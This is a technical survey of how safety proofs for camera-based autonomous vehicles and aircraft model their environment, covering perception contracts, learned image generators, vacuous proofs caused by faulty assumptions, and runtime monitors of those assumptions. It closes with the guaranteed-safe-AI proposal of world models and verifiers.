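A worst-case analysis lets the opponent choose any error within the bound, however rare. The probabilistic model of TaxiNet accounts for how often errors occur, but treats the observed frequencies as exact. Pasareanu describes two refinements. One adds confidence intervals to the frequencies, and the other adds a guard that uses the network's internal activity to reject images on which mistakes are likely. The guard accepts 82.1% of the 11,108 images, and the probabilities for accepted images are calculated from those images alone.

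In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build the statistical uncertainty into the model. They divide states and estimation errors into cells, count how often each error occurs in each state, and replace each frequency with a confidence interval. If an error occurs in 5 of 100 images, for example, the standard 95% interval for that one error runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. A model checker then finds the worst combination of probabilities that the intervals allow. The result is a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

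This guarantee allows occasional large errors, whereas a fixed bound must be wide enough to include them to allow them. But the guarantee depends on how often each error occurs, which can change with the weather even if the largest error stays the same.

Peper and colleagues therefore add a check for a new environment. They collect new runs, estimate the error probabilities again and calculate how likely the new probabilities are to lie inside the old intervals. The check distinguished the original environment from altered ones on a standard control problem, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill and a network estimates its position from images.

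The check gives one confidence value for each state. Peper and colleagues recommend using the median as the overall value, because states with few observations can make the lowest value too small to be useful. But the median can be high even when confidence is low in almost half the states. If perception errors are dangerous mainly near the edge of a lane and the new runs rarely went there, the median can be high even though there is little evidence about the states that matter most.

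## Putting a model of camera images into the proof

A perception contract keeps images out of the proof. Other researchers include them, so the proof covers the loop from the vehicle's state to the image, the network's output and the next state. The environment model must then define which images the camera may produce in each state.

### Why pixel ranges do not describe scenes

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) discusses the requirement that a network correctly recognise "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". As with red traffic lights, nobody has a formula for this set, because the images also depend on the other car's appearance, the weather and everything else in view.

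The most general environment would allow every combination of pixel values, almost all of which look like static. A verifier would probably find some that make the controller fail, although no camera would record them.

Many network verification studies instead allow small changes to stored photographs, such as ±0.05 in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that this covers noise but misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway.

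Small pixel changes don't cover small camera movements either. If a white line one pixel wide shifts sideways by one pixel on a black background, some pixels change from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. To include the shifted image, the engineer would have to allow a change of ±1 in every pixel, which admits every possible image. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by moving the camera up to 10 centimetres in a computer model of a toy bulldozer. The most affected pixel had a colour range of 1.69, on a scale where the distance from black to white is 1.73.

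### A generator in place of the camera

An engineer can train a network g that produces an image from the state s and a few latent variables z, which stand for everything else that affects the image. The admissible images in state s are the outputs g(s, z) for all z in a chosen box. Connecting g to the controller gives a single network whose only inputs are s and z, so reachability tools for state-based controllers can analyse it.

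Suppose the car in the lane example has a camera with two pixels, whose brightness is

a = z(1 + x)/2 and b = z(1 − x)/2.

Here x is the car's position and z is the amount of light, up to 1. The network estimates the position as a − b and steers by u = −(a − b). If a tool bounds each pixel separately for all positions from −1 to 1, it has to allow a = 0 and b = 1 even when the car is at x = 1. If it analyses the generator and the network together, it finds that a − b = zx, so

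x′ = (1 − 0.5z)·x + w.

With gusts of up to 0.3 metres, the car stays within 1 metre of the middle if z is at least 0.6. The engineer can now state the restriction on images as a minimum amount of light, which a sensor can measure.

Katz and colleagues applied this method to a taxiing aircraft with a small perception network. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of runway and reduced each to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. They trained the generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from recorded ones and the generator is trained to produce images that the second network misclassifies. Verification tools could not easily handle this generator, so the researchers trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, to imitate it. The combined network has four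 inputs (position, heading and two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels.

The proof divides the states into 16,384 cells, and a verifier computes the possible steering commands in each cell for all latent values. If the aircraft starts on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and then stops changing, so the result holds for all later times. A separate calculation shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states. The exceptions are states where it is near an edge and pointing outwards.

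The proof depends on the choice of latent range. After the first verification results, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator often produced unrealistic images near the ends of the range, so they narrowed it from ±1 to ±0.8. They checked that the generator still matched the recorded images about as well as before. Without such a check, an engineer could narrow the range in a way that excludes real images on which the controller fails.

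### Composition and unrolling

Katz and colleagues' calculation is imprecise in two ways. It bounds the steering command before calculating the aircraft's motion, which loses the connection between the state and the command. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by composition, analysing the generator, controller and plant together. They reduce the second by unrolling, connecting copies of this combination for two or three steps and rounding only at the end.

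For the taxiing aircraft, the region where the system settles covers 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition, and 240 with both composition and two-step unrolling. But unrolling raised the computing time from 51 to 3,955 hours.

In their second case study, a car travelling at up to 30 m/s must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle up to 60 metres away. They divide the states into 10,000 cells. The generator produces a 32 × 32 greyscale image from the distance and four latent variables. The generator and controller together have eight convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image. A colour version has 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, which relate distant parts of the image to each other.

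With one-step calculations at 20 control steps a second, the method proved no cell safe, even for an almost stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle. At 0.3 m/s the car moves 1.5 centimetres per step, but the cells are 60 centimetres wide. Rounding up lets the modelled car advance by a whole cell at each step until it reaches the obstacle. Three-step unrolling gave these results:

| Controller | Cells proved safe | Cells unsafe in simulation | Undecided |
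|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, 20 Hz | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, 10 Hz | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| Greyscale, 5 Hz | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 |
| Colour, 10 Hz | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 |

The table follows the paper's main text because the appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 Hz. At 10 Hz, the calculation took 374 GPU-hours for the greyscale version and 3,609 for the colour one. A slower controller is easier to verify because the car moves further in each step, so rounding matters less. It also drives slightly worse, as the rising number of unsafe cells shows.

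ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, consider a controller that responds continuously. They reuse the taxiing generator and approximate the combined network in each cell by a linear formula plus an error margin. The verified share of the state space is 84% with continuous control, compared with 90% at a fixed control frequency of 1 Hz, 76% at 10 Hz and zero at 100 Hz. But when they checked the error margins with two verification tools, the tools gave no answer for about 80% of the cells and refuted the margins in a few others. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the verified share only to 83%. Both the 84% and 83% figures remain unproven until a tool confirms the margins.

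### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Cai and colleagues limit each of the four latent variables in the braking study to ±0.01. During training, these variables follow a standard normal distribution, so the box contains about four in a billion of the combinations drawn in training. A box containing 99% of them would need to extend to about ±3. The proof therefore covers very little of the variation the generator learned. The latent variables also have no physical units, so nobody can say which lighting or weather the box represents.

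Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use physical quantities instead. In their colour model of the braking problem, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. They recorded 13,056 images in 240 runs of a driving simulator and trained the model on images from 150 of them. The model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million in Cai and colleagues' colour generator.

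They also improved the verification method by combining simulation with forward and backward reachability. With Cai and colleagues' greyscale generator at 20 Hz, they decided all 10,000 cells in 1,043 GPU-hours. They proved 6,536 safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. A cell counts as safe if the car is certain to stop before the obstacle within 11.9 seconds.

With their own colour model, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498 after 550 GPU-hours. They had not yet analysed most of the remaining 1,825. The perception network was convolutional and had an average distance error of 0.38 metres. A larger network with self-attention had an error of 0.17 metres, but they could verify only 10 cells with it in ten GPU-hours, compared with 120 for the convolutional network.

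The calculation lets the sun's height change freely at every step, so the sun can jump from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. This makes the check stricter than necessary but doesn't weaken the proof. The proof doesn't cover rain or fog, because the model has no latent variable for them. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their software accounts for all of its rounding errors.

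### Calculating images from geometry

An engineer can calculate the image of an object of known shape instead of learning it. In a simple camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 800, a runway marking 3 metres to the side appears 48 pixels from the centre at a distance of 50 metres and 40 pixels at 60 metres. At every distance in between, it appears 40 to 48 pixels from the centre.

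Santa Cruz and Shoukry's NNLander-VeriF (2022) uses a formal model of the perception system to verify vision-based aircraft landing. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, write the camera geometry as a network whose weights follow from the camera's parameters and the shape of a flat target, such as a stop sign. They use it to train another network that estimates the camera's position and orientation with a proved error bound. Such a bound could supply the limit E on sensor error in the lane example. It holds only if:

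- the whole target is in view
- any two camera poses that produce the same image are close together
- the black-and-white image differs from the calculated one in no more than a set number of pixels.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, work backwards from an image to the camera poses that could have produced it. They divide the possible poses into boxes and calculate in advance which pixels the target could cover from each box. When an image arrives, their program discards the boxes that are inconsistent with it and uses the target's corners to narrow down the others. In the runway example, a marking seen 45 pixels from the centre, give or take half a pixel, must be about 52.7 to 53.9 metres away. The result is a set of possible true states, like a perception contract in reverse, but it follows from geometry rather than from training data.

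Geometric methods suit signs and runway markings, which have standard shapes, but are much harder to apply to a pedestrian or a lorry with an unknown load.

### Bounding every pixel of a rendered scene

Li and colleagues start with a three-dimensional scene made of Gaussian splats, which are coloured, partly transparent blobs that software fits to photographs. Their tool, AbstractSplat, calculates lower and upper bounds on each pixel's value over a continuous range of camera positions and angles. These bounds contain every image that the scene can produce within that range. The tool can handle about 750,000 blobs.

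The bounds can be very loose. For the bulldozer and a camera movement of up to 10 centimetres, the average gap between a pixel's bounds is 0.85, while random sampling found a gap of 0.31. For a garden scene the figures are 1.10 and 0.08. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the exact gap may be somewhat larger than the sampled one. Dividing the camera range into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes longer. In a scene with pine trees, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

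### Restricting the check of a network by itself

Generators can also help when the engineer checks only the network and not the vehicle's motion. Toledo, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer proposed in 2021 to learn a model of the network's usual inputs and restrict verification to the inputs this model can produce. This removes counterexamples that look like static.

If the model generates images from latent variables alone, it doesn't specify which images belong to which state. A verifier can use it to check that a steering command never exceeds a limit, but not that the command suits the car's position. A closed-loop proof needs a model that also takes the state as an input.

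### Real images outside the model

Each approach replaces the set of real images with one that a tool can analyse, so the proof carries over only if the real images belong to that set:

| Model of the images | What has to be true of the real camera |
|---|---|
| Learned generator | some admissible latent values reproduce each real image in its true state |
| Camera geometry | the target has the assumed shape, and pixel errors stay within the limit |
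| Rendered scene | the real objects and lighting match the scene model |
| Learned input distribution | each real image is one that the model can produce |

In the lane example, suppose the car is at x = 1 in full light, and glare adds 0.5 to pixel b. The generator gives b = 0 at this position for every z, so the proof does not cover this image. The network's estimate falls from 1 to 0.5, and a gust can push the car to 1.05 metres, outside the invariant.

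To measure the gap, Katz and colleagues took each training image and used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce for the same state. Changing one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1. The measure helped them reject another generator that produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof with that generator would not have covered an aircraft with a dash in view. But they measured the distances only on the simulator images used for training, so the results don't show how well the generator would match a different runway or a real camera.

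Akinwande and colleagues tested their models on images left out of training. On the same scale, their best taxiing model has a typical error of 0.36, and the colour driving model has one of about 6.5. An error of 6.5 is as large as changing 43 of the image's 3,072 colour values from one extreme to the other. Cai and colleagues' colour generator had a larger error, about 10.6, but part of the difference may come from its training images, which are unpublished.

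An engineer could close the gap by also admitting every image within some distance r of a generated one. If every real image lies within that distance, the proof covers them all. This may be practical for the taxiing images, but for the driving images r would have to be so large that the model would also admit images altered to fool the network. The engineer would also need evidence that r is large enough. The driving test images come from 50 simulated runs. Even if all of those images were within r, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 6% of such runs contain an image farther away.

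None of the closed-loop studies with learned generators gives a guarantee for real camera images. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.

The geometric methods come closer, and both groups tested theirs on real images. Their guarantees apply to a real image if its pixel errors stay within the limit. Nobody can check this directly during operation, because the error-free image depends on the unknown camera pose. If no pose fits the image, at least one assumption must be false. But if the errors exceed the limit and a wrong pose still fits, the result may exclude the true pose.

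For controllers that use an image only to estimate the state, as in the taxiing and braking studies, a real image only has to produce the same estimate as some admissible generated image in the same state, even if the two images differ. The generator thus defines a perception contract, which engineers can test like any other. In the lane example at x = 1, light levels from 0.6 to 1 give estimates from 0.6 to 1, so the estimate of 0.5 caused by glare would violate the contract.

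## Checking the assumption before and during operation

A verifier does not check whether the assumption in the environment model is reasonable, and an engineer can write one under which even a dangerous controller passes. An assessor can look for badly written assumptions before the system goes into service. A reasonable assumption can also fail in operation, for example when glare produces an image that would not occur at any admissible light level. Detecting such a violation requires a runtime monitor, like the one that checks TaxiNet's estimates.

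### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

Restrictions can contradict each other. Suppose an engineer models a lead car whose speed always stays between 20 and 30 m/s and, to focus the check on braking, adds that it always brakes at 1 m/s² or more. Each restriction looks plausible, but after at most ten seconds the model has no further step, because braking would take the car below 20 m/s. Any safety proof is therefore vacuous from the eleventh second onwards, whatever the controller does.

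An environment model can also block just when it should produce the dangerous input. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with an automated car that has to stop before an obstacle. At each step, the environment model can place the obstacle only where the car could still stop in time. This restriction seems fair, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of it. The controller is faulty because it brakes only if full acceleration over the next second would take the car past the obstacle.

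Suppose the car stands 1 metre from the obstacle, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 3 m/s². At full acceleration it would reach the obstacle in exactly one second, so the controller lets it accelerate at 1.8 m/s². A second later the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. It needs 1.8² / (2 × 3) = 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1 metres left. A real obstacle would stay where it is, and the car would hit it. In the model, the obstacle's position is no longer admissible, so the obstacle has to move at least 0.44 metres further away. KeYmaera X therefore proves that the car never passes the obstacle.

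A controller can also make an assumption false by its own actions. A contract A ⇒ G is satisfied whenever A is false, even if G is also false. For example, A could be "cars behind keep a safe distance" and G could be "no car hits ours from behind". A controller that cuts in 5 metres ahead of another car makes A false and so satisfies the contract, even if the other car then hits it. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that programs that construct controllers automatically from a specification can produce such controllers.

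Finally, the environment model may guarantee the property whatever the controller does. Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, in *Finding Environment Guarantees*, give the example of a traffic light that must eventually turn green if a car trips a sensor. If a mistake in the environment model keeps the sensor off, the property holds even for a light that always stays red.

### The TCAS II study

To detect such cases, Chechik and colleagues replace the controller with one that may take any action at any time. If a property of all runs still holds, it holds with every controller, so the proof gives no evidence about the real one.

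The researchers applied this test to a published model of TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system that US airliners must carry. The controller was the logic on board one aircraft, and the environment was a second aircraft. All four properties held in the full model.

| Property | Time, full model | Result without the on-board logic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The escape advice is never ambiguous | 20.6 s | still holds | 3.8 s |
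| The advice never switches directly from climbing faster to descending faster | 20.8 s | still holds | 3.8 s |
| The advice does not change while the system has yet to re-evaluate the other aircraft | 27.8 s | still holds | 3.9 s |
| The rules that set the strength of the manoeuvre never overlap | 40.7 s | not guaranteed | 6.1 s |

Only the proof of the last property depended on the on-board logic. Chechik and colleagues concluded that the modellers had oversimplified, because in the model the other aircraft controlled the escape advice that the on-board logic should have computed. The third property held because its triggering condition never occurred. The test took a few seconds per property, so an assessor can run it before the main proof.

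Such errors are not rare. Chechik and colleagues cite earlier work at IBM in which 20% of the properties checked held vacuously, and each case pointed to a problem in the component, the environment model or the property.

Selvaraj and colleagues give a second faulty example, in which a safety controller supervises an ordinary driving program. The engineer assumes that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one step. Since obstacles always lie beyond the braking distance, the car cannot reach one, and the property holds even without the safety controller. But the assumption also prevents the modelled car from ever moving. The car starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the driving program can request only zero acceleration or full braking. Checking that the model has at least one run would not reveal the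 error, because a run in which the car stands still satisfies the check.

Selvaraj and colleagues therefore add two conditions to the proof:

- From every state in the invariant, the environment model must be able to leave the obstacle where it is or move it further away.
- With the controller removed, at least one run must leave the invariant.

The proof for the first faulty controller used the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle", which violates the first of these conditions. The stronger invariant "the car can still stop before the obstacle" satisfies it, but the faulty controller does not preserve that invariant, so the proof correctly fails. A corrected controller accelerates only if the car could still stop afterwards. In the example this requires 1 + 2² / (2 × 3) = 1.67 metres, so with 1 metre available the car does not move. The corrected model and a published model of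 the European Train Control System both pass with both conditions.

### A procedure for an assessor

An assessor can look for all of these errors with four tests:

1. Show that the environment can satisfy the assumption. The tool should produce runs that last for the whole period of the proof and include the hardest admissible inputs, such as a lead car that brakes at 9 m/s² until it stops. The model should also have a next step from every state it can reach.
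2. Replay recorded traces through the environment model. If the model rejects a trace, the proof does not cover that behaviour. The recordings should be ones that the engineer did not use to set the bounds.
3. Insert a known fault and confirm that the proof fails. Useful faults include a controller that does nothing, one that may do anything, and one that reacts too late.
4. Widen each bound until the proof breaks. The difference between that value and the assumed one is the margin, which belongs in the report on the proof.

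The cruise-control benchmark described earlier shows the value of inserting a fault. During the five-second run, the lead car covers about 139 metres. A follower that stays at 30 m/s covers 150 metres, so the smallest starting gap shrinks from 79 metres to about 68. The property requires only 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 metres. A controller that never brakes therefore passes, and a proof for the trained network is no evidence that the network brakes when necessary. The property still rules out some controllers, such as one that accelerates at 3 m/s² throughout.

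For the margins, take the two-car example with a gap of 50 metres instead of 40. Changing one bound at a time gives:

| Assumption | Value in the proof | Value at which the proof breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's hardest braking | 9 m/s² | above 11.25 m/s² |
| Follower's reaction time | 0.5 s | above 0.83 s |
| Follower's braking | 6 m/s² | below 5.3 m/s² |

These margins apply to one bound at a time. If the lead car brakes at 10.5 m/s² and the follower takes 0.7 seconds to react, each value is within its own margin, but the follower needs a gap of 53 metres. An assessor should therefore also vary the bounds together. At the original gap of 40 metres, all three margins are zero.

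With a neural network, a proof can fail because the tool's over-approximation has become too loose. The assessor can then report that the true limit lies between the widest bound with a successful proof and the narrowest bound at which simulation finds a real violation.

### Checking the assumption while the system runs

In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) wrote the environment assumption once and generated from it both the model for the proof and a runtime monitor. They tested this on a hand-written cruise-control program that receives four signals, including whether the driver is braking or accelerating. With every combination of signals allowed, the proof covered 949 states and took about 20 minutes. When they assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, it covered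 355 states and took less than five minutes.

Next, they changed the program so that it could no longer override the driver. The new version failed verification in the unrestricted environment but passed in the restricted one. In a motorway simulator, the vehicle crashed when the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions. The monitor identified the broken assumption, but only at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. Such a monitor is still useful during testing, when the developer can revise the assumption and repeat the proof.

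Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add a second requirement to the contract A ⇒ G: if A is false, the system raises an alarm. The monitor itself then needs checking. Their example is a program that calculates the length of a journey from satellite positions. Each line of input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude. The monitor checks that the values lie in the right ranges and that the times never decrease. They compare two versions of the program:

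| Change in the input | Program that reads number by number | Program that reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| Each point also has an altitude | mistakes the altitude for the next time, which probably triggers an alarm | ignores the altitude and gives the correct distance |
| The line breaks disappear | gives the correct distance | reads only the first point and gives a wrong distance without an alarm |

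The monitor misses the last error because it receives the numbers only after the input library has processed them. Sokolsky and colleagues check before deployment that admissible input never raises an alarm, but this check does not show that every violation raises one. A camera monitor that receives images after another program has cropped and resized them has the same weakness.

### An alarm at the moment of violation

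A monitor helps only if the system still has a safe response when the alarm comes. In the two-car example, the gap is 40 metres and the proof allows the lead car to brake at up to 9 m/s². If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² and the monitor raises the alarm immediately, the following car still does what it would have done without the alarm. It starts to brake half a second later, as hard as it can, and hits the lead car 4.2 seconds after the alarm at about 7.7 m/s. The alarm comes too late because the following car needs the whole gap and its full braking force even when the lead car brakes at 9 m/s².

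To make the alarm useful, the engineer has to keep something in reserve. Any one of these would prevent the collision:

| Reserve | What the following car needs |
|---|---|
| Distance | a gap of 45 metres instead of 40 |
| Braking force | brakes capable of 8 m/s², used at full force no later than 2.9 seconds after the lead car starts to brake |
| Time | a warning 0.44 seconds before the lead car brakes, after which the follower slows at 2 m/s² |

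The extra distance works without a monitor because it extends the proof to 10 m/s², but the other reserves require one. The amount of reserve also limits which violations the system can survive. If the lead car stops instantly, the follower needs a gap of 90 metres or 3.7 seconds of warning. Braking at 8 m/s² would not be enough, because the follower would still need 71 metres.

Setting the alarm threshold below the limit in the proof may gain very little time. Suppose the gap is 45 metres, so the proof covers braking up to 10 m/s², and the alarm threshold is 9 m/s². If the lead car's braking increases by 10 m/s² each second, it crosses the threshold only 0.1 seconds before it reaches the limit. A monitor that reads a sensor every 0.1 seconds and waits for three suspicious readings can take 0.3 seconds to detect this, and a car at 30 m/s travels 9 metres in that time. A better monitor would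 watch for an earlier warning sign, such as a stationary lorry in front of the lead car.

When the alarm comes, a fallback controller can take over, usually a simple one with its own safety proof, such as one that brakes to a standstill. The switch must happen while the system is in a state from which the fallback is safe, and the fallback's proof must not depend on the assumption that just failed. For example, if full braking is safe only when the lead car brakes at 9 m/s² or less, switching to full braking does not guarantee safety when the lead car brakes at 10 m/s².

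In the faulty obstacle model of Selvaraj and colleagues, a fallback would come too late, because the car has already accelerated by the time the obstacle's position violates the assumption. In their overly strict model, a fallback might brake the car unnecessarily.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify, for each monitored assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. It also recommends monitoring gradual changes. For instance, if a fallback takes over more and more often, the safety margin may be shrinking even though no single event has caused harm.

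### Assumptions that give early warning

A model of the system can help a monitor predict a failure. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta illustrate this with a water heater in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*. At each step, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees if the heater is on, up to 100, and falls by 10 to 20 degrees if it is off, down to 0. A fault switches the heater off permanently, but the monitor receives only the temperature and the switching commands.

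Suppose somebody switches the heater on when the water is at 0 degrees, and the next two readings are 20 and 10. According to the model, the temperature can fall only if there is a fault, so the monitor can report that the water will never reach 100. A monitor without the model would have to keep waiting. If the requirement is to reach 100 degrees within seven steps, and the temperature is below 40 after four, the monitor can report a failure three steps early, because the water can gain at most 60 degrees in the remaining three steps.

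The monitor has a separate verdict, "out of model", for readings that the model cannot produce, such as a rise from 20 to 60 degrees in one step. But an inaccurate model can cause a wrong prediction before any such reading occurs. If the real heater can add 30 degrees per step, the monitor may have already reported a failure for water at 30 degrees that could still reach 100 in three steps.

Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, proposes to choose the assumption with the monitor in mind from the start. An algorithm should analyse the system and find an assumption that meets three requirements:

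- It is sufficient to prove the property.
- A program can check it quickly from the available sensor readings.
- If the property is going to fail, the assumption fails early enough for the system to respond.

In one example, an automated car travels at 20 m/s past a line of five slow cars, any of which might change into its lane. The automated car has a laser sensor and needs 40 metres to stop. Seshia derives the assumption that the nearest slow car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three are beyond the braking distance and may move at any speed. The automated car can measure these speeds and recheck the assumption every few milliseconds.

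Seshia allows 2 seconds for the car to stop. Constant braking from 20 m/s over 40 metres takes 4 seconds, so the monitor would have to look further ahead. In the example, vehicles 2 metres wide are in the middle of lanes 3 metres wide, which leaves 1 metre between vehicles in adjacent lanes. A car drifting sideways at 0.3 m/s would cross that gap within 4 seconds.

For finite models, Seshia describes an algorithm that finds such assumptions. It builds a graph of every way the environment can force a violation, then looks for arrows whose removal would cut every path from the start to a violation. Each removed arrow becomes an assumption of the form "if the situation is a, the next situation is not b". To guarantee a warning at least T steps ahead, the algorithm considers only arrows at least T steps from a violation. It chooses the cut with the lowest total penalty. The engineer sets the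 penalty for handing over control at each arrow.

Seshia applies this to a car that has to keep another car in sight while a third may block its view. With T = 1, the algorithm finds three joint moves by the other two cars that the assumption must exclude. If one of these moves occurs, the system can alert the human driver one step before it could lose sight of the car ahead. He notes that the method is hard to scale to large models, requires a meaningful division of the road into cells, and uses a highly simplified sensor model.

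### Assumptions that the sensors cannot confirm

Some assumptions, such as a bound on the error in a position estimate, cannot be checked by direct measurement. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) therefore use monitors that estimate the probability that an assumption holds. They first verify the closed loop under explicit assumptions, then build a monitor for each assumption and combine the results. If the proof needs two independent assumptions, and the monitors give them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, the estimated probability that both hold is the product, about 0.86.

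These probabilities are useful only if the monitors are calibrated, meaning that the assumption holds about 90% of the times a monitor gives it a probability of 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues also define a measure that counts only overconfidence, because they consider missed alarms dangerous and false alarms safe. But whether a false alarm is safe depends on the fallback, since an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash. The team tested the approach on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

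They also warn against proofs that hold only under very narrow assumptions. If a proof requires zero measurement noise, its monitor will raise an alarm almost all the time on a real system. Tightening an assumption to make a proof succeed may therefore leave the system constantly in fallback mode.

For neural networks that process images, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor:

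| Monitor | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | whether conditions such as weather, light and position match the stated operating conditions |
| Out-of-distribution | whether the input resembles the training data |
| Out-of-model-scope | whether this particular network is likely to be wrong on the input |

One paper, citing work by Guerin and colleagues, describes out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for a network's errors. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. The paper also notes that most of these detectors were designed for networks that classify whole images, and that few exist for networks that locate objects, such as a runway seen from a landing aircraft. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats such detection as only one part of monitoring, alongside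 checks on the sensors, data flow, and the model's response time and outputs.

An alarm from one of these detectors also doesn't show that the assumption in a proof has failed. For example, Ruchkin and colleagues note that it is unclear how far an unusual image of a stop sign undermines a guarantee against collisions. To replace a perception assumption with a monitor, an engineer needs to know how often the monitor misses errors that violate the perception contract.

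To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 violations, the engineer has to test it on 299 independent violations, and it must detect them all. Violations are rare in normal use when the bounds are good. The 3,000 episodes that supported a bound earlier contain none, so they provide no evidence about missed alarms. The engineer therefore has to create violations in simulation or on a test track, and the measured rate applies only to violations like those.

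The same recordings can show how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000, it raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Requiring several rejections in a row reduces false alarms but delays real alarms.

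## Open environments and more capable AI systems

An engineer can bound or monitor an input only if the environment model includes it. In the examples so far, the engineer could list the inputs that matter, such as the lead car's braking, gusts of wind or the height of the sun. On a busy street or on the internet, nobody can list them all, because the surroundings include people, other companies' software and objects nobody has thought of.

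### Variables missing from the model

Seshia and colleagues write that it may be impossible to define all the variables an environment model needs for a car in rush-hour traffic, let alone describe how they behave.

A missing variable is harder to find than a wrong bound. If the model limits the lead car's braking to 9 m/s² and the car brakes at 10, a monitor can detect the difference. But suppose a mattress falls off a lorry and the model has no variable for objects on the road. A recording of the modelled variables shows only a lead car that swerves, which the model may allow. An engineer can replay thousands of such recordings without learning that the model is missing a variable.

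Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned component, which partly helps here. In their example, a car has to keep a minimum distance from any object, so it has to detect the mattress but doesn't have to recognise it. This requirement doesn't help when the car has to understand what it sees, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

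Even when an environment model includes people, their behavior is hard to specify. The designer can let each person do anything physically possible, which causes false alarms, or assign probabilities to their actions, which requires some way to estimate them. One way is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. Its accuracy depends on the data and on the features the designer chose. If the designer records speed and lane position but not whether the driver is looking at a phone, more data of the same kind will not separate distracted drivers from attentive ones.

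Seshia and colleagues therefore want the model to include the uncertainty in any number learned from data, as Peper and colleagues do with their confidence intervals for perception errors. They also propose gathering data actively, for example by putting volunteers in driving simulators, and building systems that monitor the assumptions their proofs depend on. A human operator should be able to understand these assumptions, so that the system can explain why it may be unable to keep its guarantee. The weakest assumption may be too complicated to explain, so a stronger one may be needed.

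Other software follows exact rules, but an engineer rarely has all of its code. The engineer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, whatever input it receives, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet would require a model of that server, including the bug.

### World models in guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend formal guarantees to AI systems far more capable than a cruise control. Seshia is one of the 17 authors. The proposal has three components:

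- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

These components resemble the E, Φ and verification procedure of the first section, but the world model has to cover much more than E. It has to include every future effect of the AI system that matters for the specification, and over-approximate those effects where feasible.

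Today's closed-loop tools handle networks with fewer than a thousand neurons, so they can't analyse a large language model. The proposal avoids this problem by having the verifier check the AI's output instead of the AI. For example, an AI system could propose a schedule for a power grid. The verifier would try to prove that the schedule keeps every line below its rated load for all demand the world model admits, and the operator would use the schedule only if the proof succeeded. The size of the network then doesn't matter, but the guarantee depends entirely on the world model.

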